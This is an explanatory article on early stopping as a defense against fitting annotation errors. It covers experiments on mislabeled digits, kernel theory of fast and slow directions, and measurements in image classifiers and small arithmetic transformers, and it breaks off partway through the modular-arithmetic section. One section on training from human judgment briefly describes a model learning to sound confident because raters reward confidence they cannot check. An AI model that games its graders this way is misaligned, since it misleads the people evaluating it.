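# Early stopping as a defense against fitting annotation errors, and the gap in learning speed it depends on

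## What annotation errors are and what early stopping is meant to do

Early stopping means ending a machine-learning model's training before the model fits its training data as closely as it can, or going back afterwards to an earlier saved version. One use is to defend against annotation errors, which are training labels or grades that differ from the ones the designers would endorse if they had full information. Neural networks trained on data with some wrong labels often learn the correct pattern first and fit the wrong labels later, so stopping in between can prevent the finished model from fitting most of the errors.

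Handwritten digits are a good first example because anyone can check the labels. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) took the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of single handwritten digits, and gave a fifth of them a wrong label picked at random from the nine other digits. They trained a small network for 200 passes through the data and repeated the run with ten different random seeds.

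Accuracy on the correctly labeled images rises quickly and stays high, at about 98% after five passes and 99.5% after 200 (both calculated from the training accuracies in the paper). Agreement with the wrong labels, the share of the 12,000 mislabeled images for which the network outputs the recorded wrong digit, rises more slowly. It is at most 3% after five passes, reaches 10% around pass 11 and half around pass 18, and ends at 97.9%. Accuracy on 10,000 new images, scored against correct labels, peaks at 97.3% around the fifth or sixth pass and then falls to 85.5%.

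With no wrong labels, the same network's accuracy peaks at 98.6%. Mislabeling a fifth of the images therefore lowers accuracy by about one percentage point if training stops at the best moment, and by about 13 if it runs to the end. After five passes, the network trained with wrong labels outputs the true digit for 96% of the mislabeled training images. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, saw the same sequence when they tracked correctly and wrongly labeled examples separately in a larger network, trained on small color photographs with 40% of the labels flipped at random.

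### How wrong labels enter a model

A label is the answer attached to a training example, here a digit from 0 to 9. For each image, the network outputs a probability for every possible label. The loss measures how badly these probabilities match the labels in the training set. Baygorrea and Gomes used cross-entropy, the usual choice for classification. For a single image, it equals −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the recorded label. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

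Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the training program calculates how a slight change in each of the network's parameters (about 670,000 adjustable numbers in this case) would affect the loss, then adjusts them all slightly in the direction that reduces it. The parameters w become w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient, and η the step size. Each step normally uses only a small batch of examples. With batches of 256, one epoch, which is a full pass over the 60,000 images, takes 235 steps. Training programs usually save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals, so a developer can let a run go on too long and still keep an earlier copy.

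This procedure treats wrong labels the same way as right ones. If an image shows a 4 but is labeled 9, moving probability from 4 to 9 lowers the loss on that image, so gradient descent will do this if it can. By the fifth epoch of the digit experiment, more than 90% of the training labels that the network has not yet learned to reproduce are wrong.

Memorizing a wrong label means reproducing it for a particular training example when no general rule predicts it. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) list seven definitions of memorization in *Memorization in deep learning* and complain that many papers use the word as a synonym for learning or fitting. One precise definition, from Vitaly Feldman, compares many models trained with the example to many trained without it, and subtracts the second group's chance of outputting the label from the first group's. For a handwritten 4 labeled 9, that chance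 is close to zero without the example and close to one after long training with it. By this measure a network can also memorize a correct but unusual example, such as an oddly written 7, and the survey cites evidence that doing so helps on similar rare cases. Stopping early can therefore prevent some useful learning too.

Interpolation is the end point of the process, where the model fits every training label, including the wrong ones. By epoch 200, the digit networks reproduced 99.2% of their training labels, just below the 99.9% threshold Baygorrea and Gomes set for interpolation.

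### Where the idea comes from

Neural-network researchers were using early stopping by around 1990, before wrong labels became a concern. They used it against overfitting, in which a model fits the peculiarities of its training sample and does worse on new cases. This can happen even when every label is correct. In the standard method, the developer sets aside some labeled examples as a validation set, which the model never trains on, and measures the error on that set every few epochs. The developer stops training when the error begins to rise and keeps the checkpoint from just before the rise. Validation error fluctuates, so it can be hard to tell when the rise has begun. *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation* (Prechelt, 1998) compared 14 automatic stopping criteria because most researchers chose theirs ad hoc or stopped training by hand.

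Two later papers, whose main findings the field now takes for granted, gave reason to hope that this general remedy would work against annotation errors in particular. In the first, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with a random one. The new labels had no relation to the images, yet a standard image-recognition network reproduced 100% of them with its training settings unchanged. It scored 9.78% on the test images, where guessing scores 10%. A larger network reproduced 95.2% of random labels on ImageNet, which has well over a million training images in 1,000 classes. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, and test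 error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

The usual safeguards against overfitting did not reliably prevent this. Several of the networks fitted random labels even with weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values. If a big enough network can fit any set of labels, then a defense that changes neither the data nor the network has to depend on when training stops. Encouragingly, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that networks tend to learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorize individual ones.

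Zhang and colleagues also briefly tested early stopping with correct labels. On ImageNet, with the other safeguards turned off, test accuracy peaked at 63.2% during training and ended at 59.8%. On CIFAR-10 they saw no benefit. They said only that early stopping could "potentially" help, because they had used the test set to find the best stopping point, and a fair estimate of the gain would need a separate set of examples.

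### The kinds of mistakes annotators make

Random errors are convenient for experiments because researchers can generate them as needed, but people also make other kinds of mistakes. The standard description of these mistakes is a table of probabilities, T_ij(x), where each entry is the chance that an example with input x and true class i receives label j.

In the simplest case, the chance of a wrong label depends on neither the input nor the class. For example, a worker whose attention lapses might click the wrong button, with each wrong answer as likely as any other. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) puts random slips by crowd workers in this category and describes them as probably easy to fix.

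Class-dependent errors arise when annotators often mistake one class for another. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (Zhu, Zhang and Ren, 2026) gives the example of annotators who label wolves as huskies at a roughly constant rate, whatever the background or camera angle. T then varies with i and j but not with x. When errors depend on the individual input, T also varies with x. For example, a radiologist is more likely to misread a blurry X-ray than a sharp one, so the image carries information about whether its label is wrong.

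How well early stopping works depends on how much of the error a model could learn as a rule. A random error is one that nobody could predict from the input or output once they know the correct answer. A systematic error depends on features of the input or output, so a model can learn to predict it or trigger it. The error on the blurry X-ray is systematic if blur pushes radiologists toward a particular wrong diagnosis. The wolf errors fall somewhere in between, because chance determines which wolves get the wrong label but the direction of the mistake is predictable. If annotators call more than half of all wolves huskies, a model will learn the majority label, "husky", as the correct answer for wolves.

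Real annotators make a mixture of errors. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to relabel the CIFAR-10 training photographs, with three workers per image. A single worker's label was wrong 17 to 18% of the time, close to the one-fifth error rate in the digit experiment. Taking the majority of three cut the error rate to 9%. Workers swapped trucks and automobiles far more often than other pairs, and confused animals mostly with other animals. Mistakes also depended on the individual image. When the researchers sorted the photographs of each class into five groups by visual similarity, the pattern of mistakes differed between groups by far more than chance would allow.

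In their figures, all three workers agreed on 60.27% of the images and were all correct on 59.79%. The difference is about 240 photographs on which three people, working separately, gave the same wrong answer. If mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, there would be three or four such photographs. Majority voting cannot correct the 240 wrong labels, and hiring more workers of the same kind might not either.

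### Two conditions

Early stopping works as a defense against annotation errors if there is a stopping window, a span of training in which the model has mostly learned the correct pattern but few of the errors, and if someone can find that window. In the digit experiment, the window runs from roughly epoch 5 to epoch 11. The window's width depends on the learning-speed gap, the difference between how fast a model learns the correct pattern and how fast it learns the errors.

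The window is common but not guaranteed. In the arithmetic tasks of *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks fitted the wrong labels before the correct ones. In other cases, a developer could stop early but would gain nothing. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on a training set in which a fifth of the images were automobiles with random labels. Smaller and shallower networks eventually got worse at telling cats from dogs as they fitted the automobiles, while the larger, deeper ones did best after they had fitted every random label.

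Finding the window is a separate problem. In the digit experiment, Baygorrea and Gomes could see test accuracy peak because they had 10,000 images with labels they could treat as correct. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová call the best stopping time an "oracle quantity" and note that choosing one in practice would require validation data. Clean labels, meaning labels known to be correct, are usually scarce and expensive. In medical imaging, as Zhu and colleagues describe it, software extracts labels for the large dataset from health records, while panels of expert radiologists can verify only a small part of it. Many developers have only a noisy validation set, made up of held-out examples whose labels contain the same kinds of error as the training labels. Even well-known benchmarks contain some label errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates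 that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across the test sets of ten of them. If the held-out labels share a systematic error with the training labels, the validation score can keep improving while the model learns the error, giving no sign that training should stop.

Stopping too late lets the model fit annotation errors. Yuan (2026) points out in *Robust and Efficient Training of Deep Neural Networks via Principled Stopping Strategies* that stopping too early can also hurt the model by leaving it without useful features that it would have gone on to learn.

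### Why this matters for training on human judgment

Developers train language models partly on people's judgments of the models' answers. Raters mark the better of two answers or score a single answer, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs and a grader assigns each one a reward. The grader can be a person, a program, a set of tests or another model. The designers want to maximize the true reward, which is the quality they care about, but training maximizes a proxy reward, which is the grader's imperfect measure of that quality. In both cases, the evaluators' mistakes are part of the training signal, and training pushes the model to fit them just as it does with the wrong digits.

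Some annotation errors are slips, such as a tired rater ticking the wrong box. Others are systematic. For example, a rater who cannot follow a long calculation may judge it by how confident it sounds, and a model that fits such ratings closely enough will learn to sound confident. Research on noisy labels has often assumed errors of the first kind, which are easier to handle. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) observes that much of this research treats mislabeling as a statistical nuisance and relies on random or class-level label flips, partly because researchers don't understand well how real annotation errors arise. The paper argues that these errors are structured and predictable.

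Clean labels are also harder to get for tasks like grading a long proof or a security review of a large program. Anyone can resolve a doubtful label on an image of a digit by looking at it again, but the experts who would check the grades for these tasks may have the same blind spots as the people who gave them.

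## Why correct structure is usually learned before random errors

Gradient descent treats wrong labels the same way as right ones, so the reason correct labels are usually learned first must lie in the data. Correct labels follow patterns that many examples share, so a weight change that helps the model fit one correctly labeled example tends to help it fit many others. The model gets no such help in fitting a random error, because the error doesn't follow a shared pattern. Researchers have made this idea precise in several ways, and the easiest to follow uses models whose training equations have an exact solution.

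### Fast and slow directions

Least-squares training minimizes half the sum of the squared differences between a model's outputs and the labels. Let y be the list of n training labels and u(t) the list of the model's outputs on the same examples after training for time t. Take a linear model, or a kernel method, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between examples. Gradient descent with very small steps then changes the outputs at the rate

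du/dt = ηK(y − u).

Here η is the step size, and K is a table whose entry K_ij is the similarity between examples i and j. An error on example j therefore moves the output on example i in proportion to their similarity.

The table has n eigenvectors, v_1 to v_n. Each is a pattern of values across the examples that K multiplies by a single number, the eigenvalue λ_i, without mixing it with the other patterns. The model therefore learns each pattern separately. If all outputs start at zero, the part of the labels along v_i that remains unlearned after time t is

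exp(−ηλ_i t) · (v_i · y).

The eigenvalue sets the speed. The model learns patterns with large eigenvalues quickly and patterns with small ones slowly.

Suppose a class has 100 training images, each with a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.5 to every other image. A pattern that has the same value on all 100 images has an eigenvalue of 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5. Any pattern whose values add up to zero has an eigenvalue of 0.5. So the model learns what the images have in common 101 times as fast as it learns any difference between them.

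Suppose the correct label is +1, but 20 of the images are wrongly labeled −1. The labels average 0.6, and the correct ones differ from that average by +0.4 and the wrong ones by −1.6. The average lies along the fast pattern, so the model soon outputs about 0.6 for every image, which has the correct sign even for the 20 mislabeled ones. The differences lie along slow patterns, so the outputs for the mislabeled images turn negative only after about ten times as long as the model needs to learn 99% of the average.

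Wide neural networks can behave in nearly the same way. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that if a two-layer network is wide enough and starts from small random weights, its squared loss after k steps is approximately

½‖(I − ηH)^k y‖².

H is a table of similarities between inputs that depends only on the angles between them, and for small steps the factor (1 − ηλ_i)^k is almost the same as exp(−ηλ_i k). For pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR, true labels lay much more along the top eigenvectors of H than random labels did, and the network fitted the true labels faster. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) gives the same explanation for why overparameterized models fit structure before noise.

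If each of the n labels is an independent coin toss between +1 and −1, the vector of labels has the same expected squared projection on every eigenvector. The k directions the model learns fastest therefore contain, on average, a share k/n of the randomness. The model fits that small share as early as it fits the correct pattern, so early stopping cannot keep it out.

### How far apart the speeds must be

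The formula also shows when a stopping window exists. Suppose the correct part of the labels lies along a pattern with eigenvalue λ_c and the errors lie along one with eigenvalue λ_e. The model has fitted at least 99% of the correct part once exp(−ηλ_c t) ≤ 0.01, which means ηλ_c t ≥ 4.605. It has fitted at most 10% of the errors as long as 1 − exp(−ηλ_e t) ≤ 0.10, which means ηλ_e t ≤ 0.105. A range of stopping times meets both conditions only if λ_c/λ_e exceeds 4.605/0.105, or about 44.

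The class of 100 images passes this test with a ratio of 101, and its window runs from ηt = 0.09 to ηt = 0.21. With only 40 images, the ratio would be 41, and no stopping time would meet both conditions. Looser conditions require a smaller ratio, such as 6.6 for fitting 99% of the correct part and at most half of the errors. The learning rate cancels out of the ratio, so lowering it makes an existing window last for more steps but can't create a new one.

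Real labels spread over many eigenvalues, so the two parts don't separate this neatly. Correct but unusual examples, such as the oddly written 7, also lie mostly along slow directions, so stopping early leaves some of them unfitted along with the errors.

In least squares, stopping early acts much like a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression, which adds such a penalty with strength c, keeps a fraction λ_i/(λ_i + c) of each pattern, while training for time t with η = 1 keeps 1 − exp(−λ_i t). Both keep fast patterns nearly whole and shrink slow ones. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proved that stopping at t = 1/c gives an expected error at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression, for every c.

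Slow directions also do more damage once the model fits them. If the inputs vary little in some direction, the model needs a large weight there to reproduce a given change in the labels, so it amplifies the noise it fits. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud, 2026) analyzes a linear model with two sizes of input direction. In its main example, half the directions are a tenth as large as the rest. The model learns those directions 100 times more slowly, and the noise in their weights ends up ten times as large.

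Coeurdoux and colleagues asked when the true pattern stands out from the noise in the learned weights. They conjecture that there are three cases, and support this with solved equations and simulations. A weak pattern never stands out, a strong one emerges and stays visible, and one of intermediate strength emerges but later disappears, which leaves a window for stopping. When all the directions are equally large, the intermediate case does not occur.

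### How correct labels cancel wrong ones

The same effect shows up within a single training step. In a network that distinguishes two classes, let f be the probability it gives to class 1 and let y be the recorded label, 0 or 1. With the usual logistic loss, the gradient from one example is

(f − y) · ∇h(x),

where h is the network's raw output before conversion to a probability. The direction ∇h(x) depends on the image and the current weights. The label affects only the multiplier f − y, which is negative if the label is 1 and positive if it is 0.

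Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023), in *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*, showed that in wide networks at the start of training, similar inputs have similar ∇h, the gradient of the network's pre-sigmoid output with respect to its weights. Images of the same class therefore push the weights in similar directions, except that a wrong label reverses the push. The predicted probability f starts at about 0.5 for every image, so all the pushes are about equally strong, and the net push depends on how many images have correct labels and how many have wrong ones. If a share ρ of the labels is wrong, the correctly labeled images of a class outweigh the mislabeled ones by a factor of (1 − ρ)/ρ, which is 4 when a fifth are wrong and 1.5 when two fifths are.

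After the cancellation, the update points in the same direction as it would with fully correct labels, but its length is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ, so at this stage the wrong labels only slow learning down. With a fifth of the labels wrong, the factor is 0.6, which is also the average label in the example of the 100 images.

With C classes, the advantage is larger. Each class's output starts near 1/C, so a correct label pushes the true class's output up toward 1 with C − 1 times the strength that a wrong label pushes it down toward 0. The initial ratio becomes (C − 1)(1 − ρ)/ρ. For ten classes with a fifth of the labels wrong, as in the digit experiment, the ratio is 36.

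The correct labels' advantage shrinks as the network learns. Suppose 100 almost identical images show a 4, but only 80 are labeled 4 and the other 20 are labeled 9. If f is the network's predicted probability of a 4, then at f = 0.5 the correct labels push with a total strength of 80 × 0.5 = 40 and the wrong ones with 20 × 0.5 = 10. At f = 0.8, the totals are 80 × 0.2 = 16 and 20 × 0.8 = 16, so they cancel. If the images were exactly identical, learning would end there, with the network classifying them all as 4s. But real images differ in small ways, and each mislabeled image still pushes strongly along its own distinctive features, where few other images oppose it. The network memorizes wrong labels along these directions, which are the slow directions in the spectral account.

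Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin trained a network on MNIST images of 7s and 9s with 40% of the labels flipped. At first, the gradient from the correctly labeled images was about 1.5 times as large as the gradient from the mislabeled ones. This ratio fell to about 1 by the time test error was lowest. Over the same period, the share of mislabeled images for which the network's prediction differed from the wrong label rose from 50% toward 100%. It then fell as the network began to fit the wrong labels.

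Their theorems cover the first of these phases. As long as the two groups' gradients point in opposite directions and the correct group's is larger, the loss falls on correctly labeled examples and rises on mislabeled ones. In an infinitely wide network, the correct group's advantage also shrinks steadily. They assume that the gradients stay opposed, and justify this by showing that they are opposed at the start and that ∇h barely changes in very wide networks. Their account of how the network later fits the wrong labels is based on experiments.

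Liu and colleagues had proved in their 2020 paper that both phases occur in a much simpler model. They drew n points in p dimensions from two round clouds centered at v and −v, where v has length 1. With probability Δ, they replaced each point's label with a coin toss, so about Δ/2 of the labels were wrong. They trained a linear classifier on these labels with the cross-entropy loss. The ideal boundary between the clouds is the flat surface through the origin perpendicular to v.

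The theorem holds for any Δ between 0 and 1, provided that the clouds' spread in each dimension is small enough and p/n lies between 1 − Δ/2 and 1. As n and p grow, the following then happens with probability approaching 1:

- Up to some time T, gradient descent moves the classifier in a direction well correlated with v, and its accuracy on the mislabeled points, scored against their true classes, improves.
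- Over the same period, the multipliers in the gradient shrink for correctly labeled points and grow for mislabeled ones.
- If training continues forever, the classifier reproduces every recorded label, including the wrong ones.

The lower limit on p/n ensures enough dimensions for a flat boundary to separate the points by their recorded labels. Once the classifier lines up with v, the gradient turns toward directions perpendicular to v, where memorization happens. Early learning followed by memorization does not require depth or nonlinearity. Liu and colleagues based their training method, early-learning regularization, on keeping the gradients of correctly labeled examples from fading.

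### A guarantee for clustered data

*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves the stronger result that, under three sets of assumptions, a neural network stopped at a specified time recovers all the correct labels.

The inputs must fall into K clusters of roughly equal size, with every input within a small distance ε of its cluster's center. All inputs in a cluster have the same true label, though several clusters can share a class. Labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and labels of different classes differ by at least δ.

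In each cluster, at most a share ρ of the labels may be wrong, with ρ no larger than δ/8. An adversary could choose which labels are wrong, as long as no cluster exceeds this limit.

The network has one hidden layer, a smooth activation function and fixed output weights, and trains on squared loss. The number of hidden units must exceed a bound that grows with the number of clusters and with how hard their centers are to tell apart, but does not depend on the number of training examples.

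Under these conditions, with high probability, after some number of steps the network's output is closest to the true label for every input within ε of a cluster center, including every mislabeled training example. This number of steps is at most of order K when the centers are easy to tell apart.

The theorem's limit on ρ makes sense if the network first learns the average label of each cluster. Labels lie between −1 and 1, so changing a fraction ρ of a cluster's labels moves their average by at most 2ρ, which the limit keeps to at most δ/4. An output must move by more than δ/2 to get closer to another class's label, so at least half of that margin is left for other errors.

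For two classes labeled −1 and 1, δ is 2 and the guarantee holds with up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster wrong. For ten classes spaced evenly on the same scale, δ is 2/9 and the limit drops to 2.8%. In practice, early stopping can work with far more wrong labels. When Li and colleagues replaced half of the MNIST training labels with random ones and stopped early, the network still gave the true digit for nearly all the training images.

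A second theorem explains why the wrong labels take longer to fit. If two inputs are within ε of each other but their labels differ by at least δ, any weights that fit both must be at least on the order of δ/ε away from the starting weights. When ε is small enough, the solution that ignores the errors is much closer, at a distance that grows only with the square root of the number of clusters, so gradient descent passes near it first.

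Li and colleagues also looked for fast and slow directions in a real dataset of 10,000 photographs of airplanes and automobiles. They computed how each output of a network with about 270,000 parameters responds to each parameter. Only 10 to 20 of the resulting matrix's singular values exceeded a tenth of the largest. Learning speed is proportional to the square of the singular value, so the network learns in every other direction at less than a hundredth of its top speed, a gap well above the ratio of 44. Random errors would put only about 0.2% of their squared size into the 20 fastest directions. The measurement doesn't show how much of the correct labeling fits into those few directions, which determines how much a developer gives up by stopping early.

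The assumptions do not always hold in practice. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin object that each mislabeled example needs several correctly labeled ones in practically the same location, which actual datasets often lack. If a rare disease appears in only one scan and that scan is mislabeled, its cluster has no correct label to outweigh the error. A cluster can also exceed the limit on errors when the overall error rate is low, because annotators may mislabel most of the images in one small group, as in the example of wolves labeled as huskies. Finally, the proof applies to networks that stay close to their starting weights, and networks in practice often move much further.

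### Networks that learn their own features

In the fixed-kernel account, the similarities between examples stay the same throughout training. Most practical networks change these similarities by learning features (internal representations suited to the task). Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 examines whether these networks still learn correct structure first.

In *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a two-layer convolutional network on inputs made of two patches. One patch contains a signal vector μ, multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the true class. The other contains random noise unique to that input, with variance σ² in each of d dimensions. The network can fit a label by learning the signal or by memorizing the noise patch.

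All n examples contain the signal, but each noise patch occurs in only one. Early in training, the network therefore learns the signal faster than it memorizes a given noise patch by a factor of roughly

n · SNR², where SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d).

This factor plays the same role as the ratio of eigenvalues in a kernel method. Han and colleagues assume that it stays of constant order as the problem grows and is large enough for the signal to stay ahead at first.

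They prove that the network then goes through two stages. By the end of the first, it assigns every training example to its true class, including the mislabeled ones. If training stops there, the test error is at most exp(−d/(C′n)) for some constant C′, which is tiny when d is much larger than n. By the time the training loss approaches zero, the network has memorized a fixed fraction of the wrong labels, and its test error is at least half the smaller of the two classes' flip rates. This second bound depends on their test set, whose inputs reuse noise patches from the training data, with fresh noise added, to imitate misleading background details that recur in real images.

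The order can also reverse. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a similar model in which n · SNR² is far below 1. Although all the original training labels are correct, ordinary gradient descent brings the training loss close to zero by memorizing noise patches, and the test error is at least 24%. Early stopping can't help here because the network memorizes noise before it learns the signal.

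As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose flipping a small share of the labels, chosen afresh at random, at every training step. The test error then becomes very small when d is much larger than n². Memorization stays limited because an example's noise patch no longer receives a consistent push toward one label, while the signal still gets a consistent push from the many examples with unflipped labels. In a fixed dataset with annotation errors, by contrast, the same wrong label comes back with the same example in every epoch, so its pushes add up.

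Making a network wider can lengthen the time between learning the correct structure and fitting the errors. In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) studied two-layer networks with m hidden units, trained on labels that depend on one direction in the input, plus random noise. If the output weights start small, the network learns the relevant direction in a time that does not depend on m, and begins to overfit substantially only after a time of order m. To fit the noise, the output weights have to grow by a factor of about √m, which happens slowly. As they grow, the network loses its alignment with the relevant direction, which Montanari and Urbani call "feature unlearning," and the test error rises. Networks that start with large output weights skip some or all of the phase in which they learn the direction without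 overfitting.

Wider networks also get more data in this comparison, because Montanari and Urbani hold the ratio n/(md) fixed. Their detailed results come from applying a method from statistical physics to a simplified version of the network, and simulations of actual networks agree with them. They rigorously prove only a weaker result, that the gap between training and test error stays small for times much shorter than m^(1/4).

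All three papers study networks with a single hidden layer, and none explains why Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's deeper networks did best without early stopping.

### What the gap depends on

Across these models, the gap in learning speed depends on how coherent the errors are, what share of the labels they make up, how the model represents the inputs, and how often training repeats each example.

Coherence among the errors can close the window even if their number stays the same. In the class of 100 images with 20 wrong labels, suppose the mislabeled images are all blurry, which raises their similarity to one another from 0.5 to 0.9. The eigenvalue of the pattern that separates blurry images from sharp ones then rises from 0.5 to about 6.4. The largest eigenvalue is about 52, so the ratio drops from 101 to about 8, far below the required 44.

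A larger share of random errors weakens the correct pattern in the labels and strengthens the noise. In a two-class problem with labels of +1 and −1, flipping a fraction ρ of the labels at random multiplies the correct pattern by 1 − 2ρ and adds noise with variance 4ρ(1 − ρ). When ρ rises from 20% to 45%, the multiplier falls from 0.6 to 0.1 and the noise variance rises from 0.64 to 0.99, and at 50% the multiplier is zero, so a model can't learn the pattern from the labels.

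The representation determines which examples count as similar, and so determines the eigenvalues. In the kernels that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analyze, the nonlinear part in effect adds the same constant to every eigenvalue. Adding 1 to eigenvalues of 50 and 0.5, for instance, cuts their ratio from 100 to 34. For some of these kernels, the test error is lowest at the end of training, so a smaller ratio doesn't always make early stopping worthwhile.

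Training repeatedly on the same examples gives the model time to fit isolated errors. If each visit to a mislabeled example fits 1% of the remaining error in its label, ten visits fit about 10% of the error and 69 visits fit half. Replacing repeated examples with new ones keeps the number of visits to each error low, and each new example that follows the correct pattern makes the model learn that pattern faster.

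## Measurements of the order of learning, including cases where it reverses

To find out which labels a network learns first, researchers deliberately corrupt some of the training labels. Because they know the true label of every example, they can score the network separately on the correctly and wrongly labeled ones. When the errors are random, networks learn the correct pattern first in most of these experiments. The main exceptions are networks trained on tables of modular arithmetic.

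### Image classifiers

Arpit and colleagues provided early but indirect evidence. They gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and plotted accuracy on the training labels and on a validation set. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy became high, then fell as the network fit the remaining labels. They inferred that the network learns the real pattern first, but they did not measure accuracy on the mislabeled images separately.

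Two of their other measurements support the inference. When they enlarged the training set, the time needed to fit it grew much more if some of the images were pure static than if all were real. A network can fit a new real image mostly with patterns it has already learned, but it has to memorize each static image separately. Dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step, sharply reduced how many random labels a network could fit, with little loss of validation accuracy on real data. The learning-speed gap therefore depends on the training method as well as on the data.

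Baygorrea and Gomes measured the order directly. They repeated their digit experiment with larger shares of wrong labels, again with ten runs for each.

| Wrong labels | Mislabeled images given their true digit at epoch 5 | Epoch of best test accuracy | Epoch when 10% of wrong labels are fitted | Epoch when half are fitted | Wrong labels fitted at epoch 200 | Best and final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
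| 20% | 96.3% | 5.6 | 11.0 | 18.2 | 97.9% | 97.3%, 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 4.9 | 12.0 | 20.1 | 98.0% | 96.5%, 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 4.1 | 11.8 | 20.9 | 97.4% | 94.8%, 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 3.1 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 96.2% | 86.3%, 20.0% |

Memorization starts at nearly the same point in training at every error rate, but missing the stopping window lowers test accuracy by 12 percentage points at the lowest error rate and 66 at the highest. Even with 80% of the labels wrong, the true digit is the most common label for its class, at 20% against about 9% for each of the nine wrong digits, so the network has a pattern to learn. The results were similar on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and with three other training setups on the digits. In each case, test accuracy at the last epoch averaged 36 to 40 points below the best epoch.

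A network can also match a wrong label by accident. If it misclassifies some 4s as 9s, it will output 9 for a few of the 4s that are mislabeled as 9, without having memorized anything. Baygorrea and Gomes estimated the rate of these accidental matches from the network's overall mistakes on each digit. With a fifth of the labels wrong, the network matched 0.6% of the wrong labels after one epoch, compared with the 0.5% expected by chance.

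In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) found signs of the same order in larger networks trained on color photographs. They took the gradient of each example's loss with respect to the network's last layer and measured the effective rank of these gradients, roughly the number of distinct directions they spread over. The effective rank rose while the network memorized wrong labels and fell once it had fitted them. It peaked at about 29 when all the labels were correct and about 97 when 60% were wrong. This fits the account of fast and slow directions, in which correct labels share a few directions and each random error needs its own. At the peak, 69% to 96% of the 100 examples that added most to the spread were mislabeled, depending on the experiment.

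### Small language models that learn addition

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, to add four-digit numbers. In 5% of the 40,000 training sums, every digit of the answer was wrong. For example, the answer to 3012 + 2473 might be 7143 instead of 5485. They scored only the first digit of each answer, because a model given the correct first digit nearly always completed the sum correctly.

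By step 4,000, the model gave the correct first digit for almost all the mislabeled sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. After step 5,000, it began to switch to the wrong answers, and by the end it reproduced nearly all of them. The results were similar with 2% and 10% of the answers wrong.

Unlike the digit classifier, this model still answered new sums almost perfectly after memorizing the errors. Stopping early would have changed its answers to the 2,000 mislabeled sums but hardly improved its accuracy on others.

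Du and colleagues examined the model's layers to find out why memorization did so little harm. A transformer processes its input in layers, and a final step turns the last layer's output into a score for each possible next symbol. Applying that step to an earlier layer's output shows which answer scores highest at that point. On the mislabeled sums, the fully trained model still computed the correct answer and then overrode it in a later layer. Layer 2 gave the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorized wrong digit about 10% of the time, while layer 3 gave the correct digit about 0% of the time and the wrong one about 100%.

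A model might not use a correct answer that researchers can read out of one of its layers. To test this, Du and colleagues trained other models on questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" A model needs to identify the mentor to answer correctly, but in principle it could memorize a wrong answer to the whole question without doing so. They then erased the mentor's identity from the model's internal state. This affected correct answers most, but the model also became substantially worse at recalling memorized wrong answers, so memorization had used the steps that lead to the correct answer.

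In the addition model, individual neurons accounted for some of the override. One neuron responded strongly to sums between 7,000 and 9,000. The training data gave 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, which is actually 7564, and after memorization the neuron's response to this one sum fell from 2.07 to 0.18. Its overall pattern of responses stayed much the same. Replacing such responses with those from an earlier checkpoint removed much of the memorization and brought accuracy on new sums back to 100%. These were small models with few errors, so larger models might store errors differently.

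### Arithmetic tables where wrong labels come first

In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. In addition modulo 113, 100 + 20 = 7. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, Linyu Liu and Pinyan Lu trained two-layer networks on half of the 12,769 entries in this addition table, with some answers replaced by random wrong ones. The networks received each number as a separate symbol, with no indication that 7 comes before 8. Each training step used the whole training set, so one epoch was a single step.

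Early in training, the networks' accuracy on the wrong labels rose before their accuracy on the correct ones. The difference in speed was moderate but larger when errors were rarer, and it appeared with several versions of gradient descent. Accidental matches can't explain it, because a network guessing at random among 113 answers matches a wrong label less than 1% of the time.

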